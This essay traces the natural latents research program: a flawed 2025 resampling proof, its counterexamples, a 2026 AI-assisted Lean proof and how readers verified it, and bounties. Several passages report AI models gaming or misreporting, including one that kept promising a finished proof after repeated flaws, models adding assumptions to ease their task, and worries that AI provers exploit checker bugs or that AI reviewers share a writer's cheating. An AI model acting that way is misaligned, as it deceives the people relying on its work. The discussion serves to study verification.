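The authors knew that an approximation could be a weak point. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, their call in May for solutions to a related problem, had ruled out second-order approximations unless they "provably apply globally". They meant to meet that condition by shrinking the errors.

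### Two steps that do not fit together

The approximation in the second step is accurate when the ratio of P to Q is close to 1 for every outcome. For coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.49, the two formulas differ by less than 0.01%. But the first step makes the errors small by lowering the probability of every informative outcome, without changing the ratios.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the first has probability z under P and z/100 under Q. The table shows what happens as z shrinks.

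| z | KL(P‖Q) | 2 Σ (√P − √Q)² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.167 | 2.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.0362 | 0.0162 | 2.23 |
| 0.001 | 0.00362 | 0.00162 | 2.23 |

For small z, the KL divergence is about (ln 100 − 0.99)z, or 3.62z, and the approximation is about 2 × 0.9² × z, or 1.62z. Both shrink in proportion to z, so their ratio approaches 2.23 rather than 1, and the approximation never becomes exact.

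The ratio has no upper limit. It is 6.4 when Q gives the outcome a millionth of the probability that P does, and 13.3 when Q gives it a trillionth. This happens because the KL divergence contains the logarithm of P/Q, which can grow without limit, while the sum of squared differences stays below about z. If the ratio were always 2.23 or less, the authors could have accepted a constant somewhat larger than 9.

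An invented example shows that the theorem is false, not just badly proved. A factory makes equal numbers of two types of device, A and B. It labels every A correctly, but it labels one B in a million as an A. One A in a million develops a fault, and no B does. Let X be a device's type, Y its label, and L whether it has a fault.

Once you know the type, the label adds no information about faults, so I(L; Y | X) is zero. Once you know the label, the type adds very little, since almost everything labeled A is an A. I(L; X | Y) is about 0.5 × 10⁻¹² nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If you redraw the faults from the labels alone, the few mislabeled Bs develop faults at the same rate as the As. The label is then very informative among B devices, because only mislabeled ones can be faulty. I(L′; Y | X) is about 6.9 × 10⁻¹² nats, which is 13.8 times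 the larger of the original errors, while the theorem allowed at most 9 times. If the factory mislabeled one B in a trillion, the factor would be 27.6.

In the table with a million in place of 100, the larger redundancy error only doubles when measured by squared differences, from about 1.0 × 10⁻¹² to 2.0 × 10⁻¹². The geometry of the third step is fine, but the conversion back to KL divergence fails.

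The theorem assumes that every combination of values has positive probability, while in the example a faulty B has probability zero at the start. The theorem still fails, because giving the impossible combinations a small enough positive probability meets the assumption and changes the errors arbitrarily little. The example does not count against the conjecture, because type and label almost always agree, which makes the type an excellent deterministic natural latent for this factory, whatever happens to the faults.

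### How two readers found it

Jeremy Gillen was the first to comment on the resampling theorem, under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. He wrote that the shrinking step "feels like magic", which made him suspicious of it, and that everything else made sense to him, though the faulty approximation was in the part he accepted. His suspicion was nearly right, because shrinking is valid in itself but causes a problem only through the step that follows. Wentworth replied that it did feel like a powerful technique and explained how he had found it, and the conversation ended there.

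Gillen and Alfred Harwood then took up natural latents as a project with Dovetail, a research fellowship, to practice working with the proofs. They recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they had meant to try for the bounty, but the proof came out just before they started, so they decided to work through it and improve the constant instead. They reached the flaw after about 20 hours and took several more days to understand and verify it.

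They found the flaw through a numerical test. Gillen says in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that they had already gone through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. Before trying to prove a smaller constant, they wanted numerical evidence that one was possible, and the computer returned a distribution that broke the existing bound. Gillen was sure this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in his code. His suspicion was reasonable because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and the distribution put nearly all its probability on a single outcome, so the errors to be compared were tiny differences between much larger numbers.

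They computed the case again with SymPy, a program that can calculate to as many digits as the user asks for. The violation was still there, and resampling had multiplied the larger redundancy error by more than 10. After confirming this, they went back to the proof and found the incorrect step.

They reported it in mid-October 2025, and the authors set aside the day to check. In their first reply, the authors admitted that they had found similar numerical counterexamples themselves, also with nearly all the weight on one outcome, and like the other pair had taken them for numerical error. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the published post, includes plots of the worst errors that an optimizer could find, and there too the authors attributed some irregularities to noise from failed runs. The plots suggested a true factor of about 8, reassuringly just under the 9 in the theorem.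 Another plot suggested that if the mediation error is also counted, the resampled error never exceeds about the sum of the original three. Beside it, the authors wrote that they were not sure what had happened at one point on the axis.

The authors were also unconvinced when they first looked at the algebra. Gillen and Harwood had shown that the next term of the expansion does not shrink. The authors pointed out that the whole expansion is multiplied by P, which does go to zero, so the term might be harmless. The multiplied term does go to zero, but the terms they had kept do so at the same rate, so the ratio in the table does not change. After working through the code, they agreed that the approximation needs Q/P to be close to 1 and that shrinking does not ensure this.

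The two pairs then found worse counterexamples. The error ratio kept climbing at probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and a family of distributions in which it goes to infinity was soon posted in the thread, so no larger constant could replace the 9. Requiring mediation did not restore the factor they had hoped for from the plot either. In one of Gillen and Harwood's examples, the resampled error was 3.39 times the sum of all three original errors and more than 9 times the largest of them. SymPy itself turned out to have a bug that occasionally dropped precision without warning, and Harwood and Gillen moved to Mathematica.

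Nobody else had come close to finding the flaw. LessWrong readers gave the proof of August 22 more than 120 points, and the comments under it are mostly congratulations. One reader wrote a summary for a friend after reading only the opening recap. Another engaged with the proof itself and looked for a way to avoid the Pareto argument, but that argument comes after the false theorem. Eight weeks is still a short time for an error of this kind to last. It was found that soon with some luck, because two people with time set aside for the work wanted a better constant and so had a reason to compute examples.

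### What depended on the theorem

A few days into the discussion, the authors were more than 80% confident that they were looking at "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". The damage turned out to be smaller, and their main paper still held up. The proof of August 22 failed, since every later step started from the resampled latent, and the authors added a note at the top saying that one step was invalid and that they could not repair it.

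*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) is dated September 5, two weeks after the failed proof. It concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X and Y but explain them with different latents. Provided that Bob's latent makes X and Y independent, Alice can be sure that hers is a function of it, whatever it is, exactly when hers is a natural latent. The paper defines natural latents by the deterministic conditions from the start.

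The main theorem says that a latent M which mediates between the observables nearly determines any variable R that can be read off either of them. The published proof manipulates diagrams, but for two observables there is a shorter way to check it:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X; Y | M) + H(R | X) + H(R | Y).

For someone who knows M, the uncertainty about R consists of a part that learning X would remove and a part that would remain. The part that would remain is at most H(R | X). The part that X would remove is at most what X reveals about Y and R together, which is I(X; Y | M) plus whatever X still reveals about R once Y is known. That last amount is at most H(R | Y). The argument does not involve resampling, small errors or square roots.

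A reader can check the paper's worked example the same way. Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1000, and R records which side came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines R. The second leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The tosses are independent given the bias, so by the inequality, the bias leaves at most that much uncertainty about R.

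The proof of the converse is also short. Bob can use either X or Y as his latent, since conditioning on either one makes the two observables independent. If Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, then each observable must determine it, which is the deterministic redundancy condition.

The theorems in *Natural Latents* needed no correction, but the flaw narrowed the range of cases they were known to cover. When the authors introduced the paper on the forum, they wrote that their recent theorem let them use the cleaner deterministic definition "without sacrificing generality", because wherever a stochastic natural latent existed, a deterministic one would too. They later added an update saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open. Someone who found only a stochastic natural latent in data could no longer assume that the paper's theorems applied.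 The flaw did not affect the authors' older results on deterministic latents, which had separate proofs, or a 2024 method for constructing natural latents by resampling three or more observables.

### Changing the measure of error

The authors tried to repair the proof in numbered updates under the original post. They conjectured a broad replacement, which Lorell soon refuted numerically, and then proved a narrow case of it with the help of an AI model. In this case, if you force the original distribution to satisfy both redundancy conditions, one after the other, the KL divergence from the original to the outcome is at most the sum of the two separate errors.

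This is true and takes only a few lines to prove, but it avoids the difficulty instead of removing it. KL divergence is an average over its first argument, which here is the original distribution. In the factory, no B was faulty before resampling, so the faulty Bs that cause the difficulty have no weight in that average. The failed theorem required an average over the resampled distribution, where faulty Bs do occur.

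Another update suggested that KL divergence might be the wrong measure of error. On October 31, 2025, Lorell published a version of the resampling theorem that uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. This is the average of the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their midpoint, which is the average of the two distributions. The midpoint gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 2. With a millionth in place of a hundredth, the logarithm contributes a factor of 13.8 to the KL divergence, but at most ln 2, about 0.69, to the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

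The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence also obeys the triangle inequality, so Lorell could add up the sides of the path with no approximation and no shrinking. If the latent's three errors are all at most ε in this measure, then after resampling one redundancy error is zero and the other two errors are at most (2√ε + √ε)², which is 9ε. This is the same factor of 9 as before, but it now has a valid argument behind it and covers mediation as well as redundancy.

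One commenter who had seen the earlier discussion had an AI model write a program to search for counterexamples. The program found none, though the commenter said they had not read the code. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the program raised every probability below 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, and a faulty mislabeled device in the factory has probability 5 × 10⁻¹³. Such a search would probably have missed the worst counterexamples to the August theorem too.

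The new theorem did not complete the larger proof, because the Pareto argument depends on logarithms that split into one part for X and another for Y, and the equations for Jensen-Shannon divergence do not split that way. Lorell also said he was not sure whether to move the whole theory to the new measure. The case for KL divergence is that it reduces to familiar quantities, such as the entropy H(L | X), which is the average number of bits needed to specify L for someone who knows X. Jensen-Shannon divergence has no equally direct interpretation for a latent, though it measures how well a single sample tells two distributions apart.

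### The search for a worst case

Gillen and Harwood kept working part time on the original conjecture, which uses KL divergence. They expected it to be true and published their evidence in January 2026. They compared the smallest total error achieved by any stochastic latent with the smallest total error achieved by any deterministic one. The worst ratio they could find was about 1.82.

A case close to their worst one can be worked out by hand. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it that is wrong 11% of the time. A constant latent has no redundancy error, but it explains none of the agreement between X and Y, so its mediation error is their mutual information, 0.50 bits. A latent that copies X has no mediation error and X determines it, but knowing Y still leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty about it. They found no deterministic latent that does noticeably better than these two.

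A noisy latent L does. When X and Y agree, L equals their common value 95% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, L is a fair coin toss. The mediation error is 0.070 bits and each redundancy error is 0.103 bits, for a total of 0.275 bits. The ratio of 0.50 to this total is 1.82.

For two-valued X and Y with even odds, Harwood and Gillen came close to a proof. They worked out the best stochastic latent exactly, as a root of a polynomial of degree six, and showed that every small change to it raises the total error. They did not rule out a better latent far from this one, though they thought doing so would not be hard. For uneven odds and for three-valued variables, they had only searches. The worst three-valued ratios clustered around 1.79. A few runs gave higher ratios, but this time they checked and found that the optimizer had got stuck.

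They also had a plan for the general case. A constant latent has an error of I(X; Y), a copy of X has an error of H(X | Y), and a copy of Y has an error of H(Y | X). The best deterministic latent therefore has an error no larger than the smallest of these three. If every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of that smallest value, the conjecture would follow.

A commenter showed that this plan cannot work. Suppose two strings of 200 random bits share their first 100 bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, with zero error, but each of the three simple latents has an error of 100 bits, so no fixed multiple of the natural latent's error can bound theirs. The authors accepted the point, which leaves the plan usable at most for variables with too few values to contain both a shared part and a private part.

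The searches are decent evidence for the conjecture, but like those of August 2025, they relied on an optimizer, which tends to find typical cases and miss extreme ones. Larger variables also gave it more places to get stuck. Harwood and Gillen called the evidence "moderately strong" and said they had no good leads on a general proof. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one in a year or two. Seven months later, Lorell published a machine-checked proof that AI models had helped write.

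## The machine-checked natural latents proof of 2026

On August 11, 2026, David Lorell announced a new proof of the conjecture, with a constant of 1771. He had spent about a month trying ways to prove theorems with large language models, and they helped him produce this proof, which Lean accepts. Lorell published the Lean files but no prose proof, joking that the argument was unfit for "even impolite human company". He also said he had not gone over its internals very carefully.

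The program had its theorem back, but nobody could explain why it was true. Readers could still rely on it if the formal statement matched what Lorell meant, and much of the discussion under his post was about how to check that.

### The statement

For any latent L, let S(L) be the sum of its three stochastic errors:

S(L) = I(X; Y | L) + I(L; X | Y) + I(L; Y | X).

For a latent Γ that is a function of the pair (X, Y), let D(Γ) be the sum of its three deterministic errors:

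D(Γ) = I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y).

The theorem says that for every joint distribution of two observables with finitely many values, there is a Γ such that

D(Γ) ≤ 1771 · S(L) for every latent L.

If some latent approximately satisfies the stochastic conditions, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is larger by at most a constant factor. That constant does not depend on how many values the observables can take.

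The 2025 claim bounded each error separately. It said that if each stochastic error was at most ε, there was a deterministic latent with a mediation error of at most 9ε, one redundancy error of at most 9ε and the other exactly zero. These add up to at most 18ε, so the old claim would have given the new inequality with 18 in place of 1771. Conversely, three stochastic errors of at most ε add up to at most 3ε, so the new theorem keeps each deterministic error below 5313ε. Lorell called the new form stronger than what he and Wentworth had been aiming at. It does give a better bound when only one of the three stochastic errors is large, but apart from the constants the two forms are roughly equivalent.

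The new statement is also weaker in one respect. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* had claimed that a latent exists with no error on one redundancy condition, which means that one observable would completely determine the latent's value. Lorell's theorem allows some uncertainty about that value given either observable.

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters a great deal here. A theorem saying only that for every distribution there is some constant that works would be nearly worthless, because the constant could simply be the ratio of the two best errors for that distribution. Only the case where the stochastic error is exactly zero would need an argument, and Wentworth and Lorell had understood that case long before. Written formally, this weaker statement looks very much like the right one. Lorell's explicit constant of 1771 removes the danger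 of confusing them, since a number written into the theorem can't depend on the distribution.

### Who checked it, and how

Lean's kernel checks every step of such a proof, which mattered more than usual in this case. One commenter had spent around two weeks trying to get the same result from Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. The model produced a claimed theorem with a large constant, but the commenter didn't trust it and asked for a formal version. The commenter gave up after a week of assurances that only a couple more sessions were needed. By then the model had found and repaired flaws dozens of times, and it was no longer clear how much of the argument was valid, a question that Lean's acceptance of the proof would have settled.

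It would not have shown that the theorem meant what its readers thought. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn mathematicians who want to formalize their papers with AI about this limit. A reader of Lorell's post raised the same worry, saying that in their experience a model can easily prove something other than the intended theorem, even when the proof is short and comprehensible.

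The best answer came from a commenter who had formalized the conjecture independently, by hand, before Lorell's post. The commenter then obtained a proof of that version also, using Lorell's files and a small amount of code to bridge the differences between the two sets of definitions.

This is a much stronger check than comparing two statements by eye. Suppose a wrong definition in Lorell's files had made D(Γ) always zero. Lean would have accepted his theorem immediately, but a theorem about the wrong quantity implies nothing about the correctly defined one, so nobody could have written the bridging code. Once the second version has a proof, Lorell's definitions no longer matter. Readers then need to trust only a statement that a person wrote, the library definitions it uses, and the kernel.

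The same commenter also ran the proof through comparator, the tool that matches a theorem against a trusted file of statements, and concluded that there was no need "to trust any AI output at all". Ordinary Lean checking assumes that whoever wrote the code wasn't trying to fool the checker. That assumption is harder to rely on when a model has spent weeks working only to make Lean accept a file. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, reports the skeptics' case that Lean had a soundness bug, that it may have more, and that AI systems will exploit whatever passes the test. The post itself takes the more moderate position that Lean code is an important signal, but that someone needs to run some tests first if an AI wrote it. It links to an account of the bug dated August 1, ten days before Lorell's announcement, so people had good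 reason to take the extra precaution.

Other readers made lighter checks. One read the top-level theorem and, usefully, the custom definitions beneath it, and thought they expressed the conjecture correctly. Someone who called the subject "above my head" posted a comment written by Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. In it, Claude reported rebuilding a later version of the files from a clean copy and finding that all 8734 build jobs succeeded, no step was unfinished, and the proof relied on exactly three axioms. These are the standard axioms that most mathematics in Lean uses. Under them, two statements that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and related objects become equal when grouped together. An invented axiom that assumed the difficult part would have appeared in the list of axioms.

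People trusted AI reviewers' opinions less than their build results. One commenter had a team of Sol and Opus models look for exploits and compare the Lean theorem with the intended one. The models reported no problems, and the commenter joked that the proof was probably real unless they were all conspiring. Another person replied seriously that the models wouldn't need to conspire, because a model reading AI-written text may adopt the frame of mind of the model that wrote it. If the writer was inclined to cheat and hide it, the reviewer might do the same.

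Nobody offered evidence that this happens, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Models with similar training could overlook the same mistake without any inclination to cheat. The person with the independent formalization had seen models add assumptions to make their task easier. In this theorem, assuming that each observable has at most ten values would have produced a true statement far weaker than the conjecture, and a reviewing model might consider the assumption a harmless technicality. The handwritten version had no such assumption, so a proof that depended on one could not have satisfied it.

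Lorell's decision not to write a prose proof also avoided the risk of a mismatch between the prose and the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general. Lorell's proof has no accompanying article, so the only English text that has to match the Lean code is a statement a few lines long.

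### Lowering the constant

Lorell refused to describe where the constant 1771 came from, partly because he hoped to replace it soon. He was aiming for something between 2 and 5. A commenter reported that Fable had brought it down to 698, and a later revision reached 96, the lowest figure in the discussion. Someone opened a prediction market on how low the constant would get by the end of September, with two extra weeks to verify proofs.

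In Lorell's numerical tests, the worst ratio between the best deterministic error and the best stochastic error was consistently about 1.838, close to the 1.82 that Gillen and Harwood had found in January. He took this to be roughly the true value. One commenter doubted it and asked whether he would be interested in a Lean proof of a figure above 1.9. A result in the repository of satchlj, who also worked on extending the theorem, then raised the lower bound to 1.948. So for some distribution, every deterministic latent has at least 1.948 times the error of the best stochastic one, and the true constant lies between 1.948 and 96.

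The correction is modest, but this is the second time that numerical searches in this program have understated the worst case. In 2025, they suggested a finite factor where none existed. This time, two groups found nearly the same number, which made it look more reliable than it was. Both groups ran optimizers on small examples, and two such searches may agree only because they stopped in the same place.

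A ratio above 1 also rules out a tempting way to prove the theorem. One forum reader had suggested looking for a Γ that carries exactly as much information as L does about X, about Y and about the pair. For such a Γ,

H(Γ | X) = H(Γ) − I(Γ; X) = I(L; X, Y) − I(L; X) = I(L; Y | X),

so its redundancy error on that side is the same as L's. The same holds on the other side, and the mediation error doesn't change either, because it depends only on these three amounts of information. If every L had such a Γ, the constant would be 1. The noisy coin that Gillen and Harwood studied had already suggested that this was impossible in general, and the lower bound of 1.948 confirms it. A proof along these lines would have to let the amounts differ slightly and keep track of the cost.

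The commenter who had doubted the figure of 1.838 also asked Lorell how small the constant had to be, and whether 500 would be materially different from 1771. Lorell answered that he wanted it as small as possible, mainly because a nearly tight proof would probably reveal more of the problem's structure. The size also matters to anyone who wants to apply the theorem.

Every pair of observables X and Y has three trivial deterministic latents: a copy of X, a copy of Y, and a constant, whose error is I(X; Y). The theorem is informative only when it guarantees a latent better than the best of these three.

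One example is a coin whose bias L is equally likely to take any value, tossed in two batches of 1000. The tosses are independent given L, so there is no mediation error. Adding either batch to the other doubles the data and narrows the estimate of L by a factor of √2, which provides half a bit of information about L. Each redundancy error is therefore about 0.5 bits, and S(L) is about 1 bit. For this L, Lorell's theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1771 bits. A constant latent, which carries no information about the coin, has an error of only 3.9 bits.

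Longer batches help very slowly, because each doubling of their length raises I(X; Y) by half a bit while S(L) stays at about 1. The table shows how long each batch must be before the theorem, applied to the bias, improves on a latent that carries no information.

| Constant in the theorem | Tosses needed in each batch |
|---|---|
| 1771 | about 10¹⁰⁶⁷ |
| 96 | about 10⁵⁸ |
| 5 | about 5000 |
| 2 | fewer than 100 |

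So for the program's most familiar kind of example, a constant of 500 is as useless as 1771, but 5 would be a real improvement. The theorem is more useful when the observables share a lot of information and a latent captures it almost perfectly. Suppose two strings of 200 random bits nearly agree on their first 100 bits and are otherwise independent, and some latent has a total error of 0.01 bits. Each trivial latent has an error of about 100 bits. The theorem guarantees one with an error of at most about 17.7 bits if the constant is 1771, and less than 1 bit if it is 96.

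### A stronger version that is false

Because the errors are added together, Γ could mediate worse than L and make up for it with lower redundancy errors, or the other way round. One commenter disliked this and wanted a theorem that requires Γ to mediate at least as well as L and bounds the deterministic redundancy error by a multiple of the stochastic one. If this version was false, the commenter wanted to know how it failed.

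The comment by Claude Opus 5 gave a counterexample that anyone can check. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability q. The latent V shows X with probability t and is otherwise blank. When V is blank, it explains nothing about the agreement between X and Y, and when it shows X, it explains everything. Its errors are

I(X; Y | V) = (1 − t) · I(X; Y), I(V; X | Y) = t · h(q) and I(V; Y | X) = 0,

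where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

A deterministic Γ that mediates at least as well cannot be constant, because a constant Γ has a mediation error of I(X; Y), which is too large for every t above zero. Γ must therefore give at least two different labels to the four possible pairs 00, 01, 11 and 10. In that order, the pairs form a ring in which neighbors differ in one bit, and the label must change at least twice on the way around. Each change falls between two pairs that have the same X or the same Y. Knowing only that shared value leaves the label uncertain, which adds h(q)/2 to the redundancy error. The total is therefore at least h(q), and copying X achieves exactly that.

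V had a redundancy error of t · h(q), so the ratio is 1/t, which no constant can bound. For example, it is 10 if V shows X a tenth of the time and 1000 if V shows it a thousandth of the time.

This example does not contradict Lorell's theorem. With q at 11%, I(X; Y) and h(q) are both about 0.50 bits, so V's total error is about 0.50 bits for every t, and the constant latent's total error is about the same.

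The failure also depends on requiring Γ to mediate at least as well as V. If Γ may be up to 0.01 bits worse, a constant, which has no redundancy error, becomes acceptable once t is below 0.02. The ratio then never exceeds about 50 in this example. If Γ may have up to twice V's mediation error, the ratio stays below 2. The difficulty arises because a stochastic latent can be a copy of X with any given probability and a constant otherwise, while a deterministic latent has to be one or the other.

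The commenter accepted that the strong version was false and turned to a weaker one that Opus had also proposed, which gives the mediation error a weight w in both sums and requires a single constant that works for every w. Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1. It implies a bound for any other weight, but the constant grows as w moves away from 1 in either direction. The open question is whether that growth is necessary.

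A model wrote this argument too, and someone who couldn't follow it posted it. But the argument is only a few lines long, so another person could read it and agree that it was correct without needing Lean.

### Two results that did not match their descriptions

Twice in the weeks of follow-up work, a formal theorem differed from what people expected from its description. The revision announced as proving 698 did prove that number, but only as a bound on an intermediate quantity. The two theorems intended for other people to use still had 1771, which Opus noticed when it checked the revision. Anyone who used the published theorem would still have got a true result, but a weaker one than announced. The mismatch shows that a successful build doesn't confirm the number in the announcement.

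Mathematicians met the same problem on a larger scale that autumn. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted Xena's count of the papers that OpenAI had released with Lean code. For about 38 of 290, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. One wrong headline among the handful of results from Lorell's post is unremarkable by that standard.

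The second mismatch concerned the content of a theorem. With help from GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, satchlj proved a bound that holds for any number of observables and depends on that number. After looking over the formal statements and definitions, satchlj was happy with them, but realized while posting the announcement that the theorem covered a different redundancy condition from the intended one.

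With more than two observables, there are two natural redundancy conditions. The weak condition requires that leaving out any one observable loses almost no information about the latent. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* illustrates this with a biased die, since 999 rolls give about as much information about the bias as 1000 do. The strong condition requires that any single observable be enough. A single roll gives little information about the bias, so the bias meets only the weak condition.

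For two observables, "all but one" and "any one" mean the same thing, so the distinction doesn't matter in Lorell's theorem. They differ once the theorem is generalized to more observables, and the difference affects what the theorem is useful for. Suppose a thousand sensors measure the temperature of a room, and two people each read a different one. Under the strong version, there would be a Γ that each person could nearly work out alone. The weak version guarantees only a Γ that someone can work out from 999 readings, which doesn't help two people with one reading each.

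A quick update fixed the error, and the files then contained bounds for the weak condition, the strong one and everything in between. The episode is informative because a person who knew the subject had read and approved the statements without catching the error, though it was found soon afterward. Nobody in the discussion reported a second, handwritten formalization of the many-observable theorem, so that theorem has had a weaker check than the original.

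### Using a theorem without understanding it

Lorell called his ignorance of the proof's internals both a drawback and a selling point of working in Lean. Langley (2026) makes the case for the selling point in software in *We have proof automation now*, arguing that once a statement is correct, in theory only the proof's existence matters, not its contents. In the natural latents program, the theorem can be used for most of what Wentworth and Lorell wanted in 2025. A stochastic natural latent found in data again implies that a deterministic one exists, although with a much worse bound. They had also planned to compute that deterministic latent.

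The theorem alone gives no practical way to carry out that last step, because it guarantees that a good Γ exists without identifying it. If X and Y have two values each, there are only 15 ways to group the four pairs, and one can try them all. If they have ten values each, there are 100 pairs and about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ ways to group them. Lorell therefore wants a constructive proof, one that shows how to build Γ. Until he has one, people will have to use an optimizer and hope that it finds a good function, and they can use the theorem only to decide whether to keep looking.

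Some readers wanted an explanation more than a method. One was relieved to have the result but asked Lorell why the problem had turned out to be "so cursed". Perhaps the proof would be short in the language of some missing theory, in which case the Lean files might contain hints of that theory. Or perhaps the conjecture was unnatural and had no elegant proof. Lorell had no idea, but hoped to find out from a simpler proof. The person who had given up on Fable promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant, but made no such promise for a proof with a constant of 1771.

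The 2025 announcement had offered this kind of insight. Its authors were as pleased with what the proof had taught them about natural latents as with the theorem, and the part about optimizing and merging latents is still valid. In 2026 they had a correct theorem but hardly any idea why it was true.

Understanding a proof also helps when definitions change. Langley acknowledges that people need to structure software proofs so that they can adapt them when the code changes. When Lorell considered switching to Jensen-Shannon divergence in 2025, he could predict which part of the old argument would break because he knew how it used logarithms. With a proof he hadn't studied, he would have to ask the models to try again and see whether they succeeded.

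Opus listed the main tools in the 698 version and warned that they were specific to two observables and might not extend easily. satchlj still had a proof for any number of observables, and credited it mainly to GPT-5.6. So someone can extend this theorem without a human-readable proof to start from, at least when a model does most of the work and Lean checks it.

The list of tools also gives readers a place to start. One of them is maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y. It is 0 when X and Y are independent. It is 1 when their values fall into separate blocks, because each observable then determines the block label, which is the natural latent in the exact case. A maximal correlation just below 1 is a sign that such a label almost exists, so it makes sense that a proof of the approximate theorem would use this quantity. Many people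 outside alignment research know maximal correlation, since it is a standard tool of probability theory.

One commenter, who had spent many tokens but little personal time on the problem, found it a fun challenge but doubted that the result mattered much for the wider study of natural abstractions. Other questions seemed more important. If that is right, an unreadable proof is a sensible way to settle the question and move on. But the program's larger aim is a theory of abstraction that people can use to understand AI systems, and an unreadable proof is less suited to that. *The Plan*, the program's own planning document, expects that if powerful AI arrives soon, researchers will have to hand some of the work to AI, and that human understanding will then be the bottleneck, because someone has to tell real progress from slop. Lean can help by rejecting false proofs, but it can't determine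 whether a conjecture was worth a month of work or whether natural latents are the right definition of a concept.

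## Bounties, prizes and training: paying for proofs and readers

Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty on the natural latents conjecture. Other sponsors in this small field have paid people to explain its theories or to learn enough mathematics to read them. The sums range from a few hundred dollars to $50,000. Before 2025, hardly any sponsor set out to pay for proof checking, although some of the money led to it anyway.

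### Two bounties for proofs

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the conjecture, with themselves as the only judges. For stochastic errors of at most ε, they would accept deterministic errors of 2ε or 3ε and would use their own judgment about anything much larger. The bound had to shrink to zero with ε and also hold for large ε. They wanted about as much rigor as in their own forum posts. A counterexample might earn part of the money, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar conjectures.

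In May the sponsors offered another $500 for a harder problem, in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*. It concerns "redunds", their name for variables that two observables X and Y both reveal. Γ is a redund if its two redundancy errors, I(Γ; X | Y) and I(Γ; Y | X), are at most ε. Unlike a natural latent, it doesn't have to make X and Y independent. A redund Ω is maximal if it contains nearly all the information about X and Y that any other redund contains. The sponsors wanted a proof that every pair of variables has a maximal redund, that it is nearly a function of the pair, and that all its errors are small multiples of ε. Such a proof would also have settled the April problem and earned $1,000 in total. To encourage people to share partial results, the sponsors said they might divide the money among everyone whose steps the final proof needed.

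On August 22, Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof of the April conjecture, declared its bounty closed and claimed the $500. When the proof failed, they withdrew the declaration but set no new terms. They never corrected the notice on the May bounty, which still lists the April bounty as claimed. Lorell's machine-checked proof settled the April conjecture in 2026, though even the improved constant of 96 is far above the 2 or 3 they had asked for. They have announced no payment to anyone else for either problem.

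The sponsors won their own bounty, so nobody had to judge the August proof. If an outsider had submitted it, the sponsors would have had to read it before paying. They might also have taken their numerical counterexamples more seriously as evidence against someone else's theorem.

People who tried for the April bounty checked one another's work. One participant described two noisy binary variables for which every deterministic latent they had tried had more than five times the error of a stochastic one. Another noticed that the argument assumed an independence that didn't hold. The first participant agreed, restated the claim without that assumption, and confirmed the figure with handwritten code. Someone then tried a latent the first participant hadn't, the logical AND of the two variables, which lowers the factor to about 2.5. The claim was only a possible obstacle to a proof, so none of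 them could expect to be paid for this work.

### The counterexample to the May conjecture

The May conjecture is easy to prove when ε is zero. The proof uses a graph with a node for each value of X and each value of Y, and a line between two values if they can occur together. An exact redund has the same distribution given either of two joined values, so it has the same distribution given any value in a connected group. The label of the group is therefore a maximal redund.

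This proof fails once errors are possible. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y copies it with one error in a million. All four combinations of X and Y can occur, so there is only one group and its label carries no information. But X is a redund with an error of about 0.00002 bits, and a maximal redund would have to capture it.

A commenter on *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* built a counterexample to the whole conjecture by repeating a noisy pair many times. The commenter left one step unproved, calling it intuitively obvious but perhaps annoying to prove. They also posted an attempt by OpenAI's o3, but hadn't verified it because they were tired of searching the model's output for mistakes.

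The missing step is short. It uses a million independent pairs, each consisting of a fair bit Xᵢ and a copy Yᵢ that is wrong 1% of the time. Any single Xᵢ is a redund with an error of ε = 0.081 bits. If the conjecture held with a factor of 3, some Ω would leave at most 0.24 bits of uncertainty about each Xᵢ. But Ω must also be a redund itself, so each of its two redundancy errors is at most 0.24 bits over all the pairs together. Because the pairs are independent, the errors on separate pairs add up to no more than these totals, so on at least one pair the two errors together are less than a millionth of a bit.

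Ω is then almost an exact redund over that pair. All four combinations of the two bits can occur, so an exact redund would carry no information about them. Ω carries so little information that more than 0.98 bits of uncertainty about Xᵢ remain, while the conjecture allows at most 0.24. A larger constant doesn't help, because the bound fails for any fixed constant given little enough noise and enough pairs.

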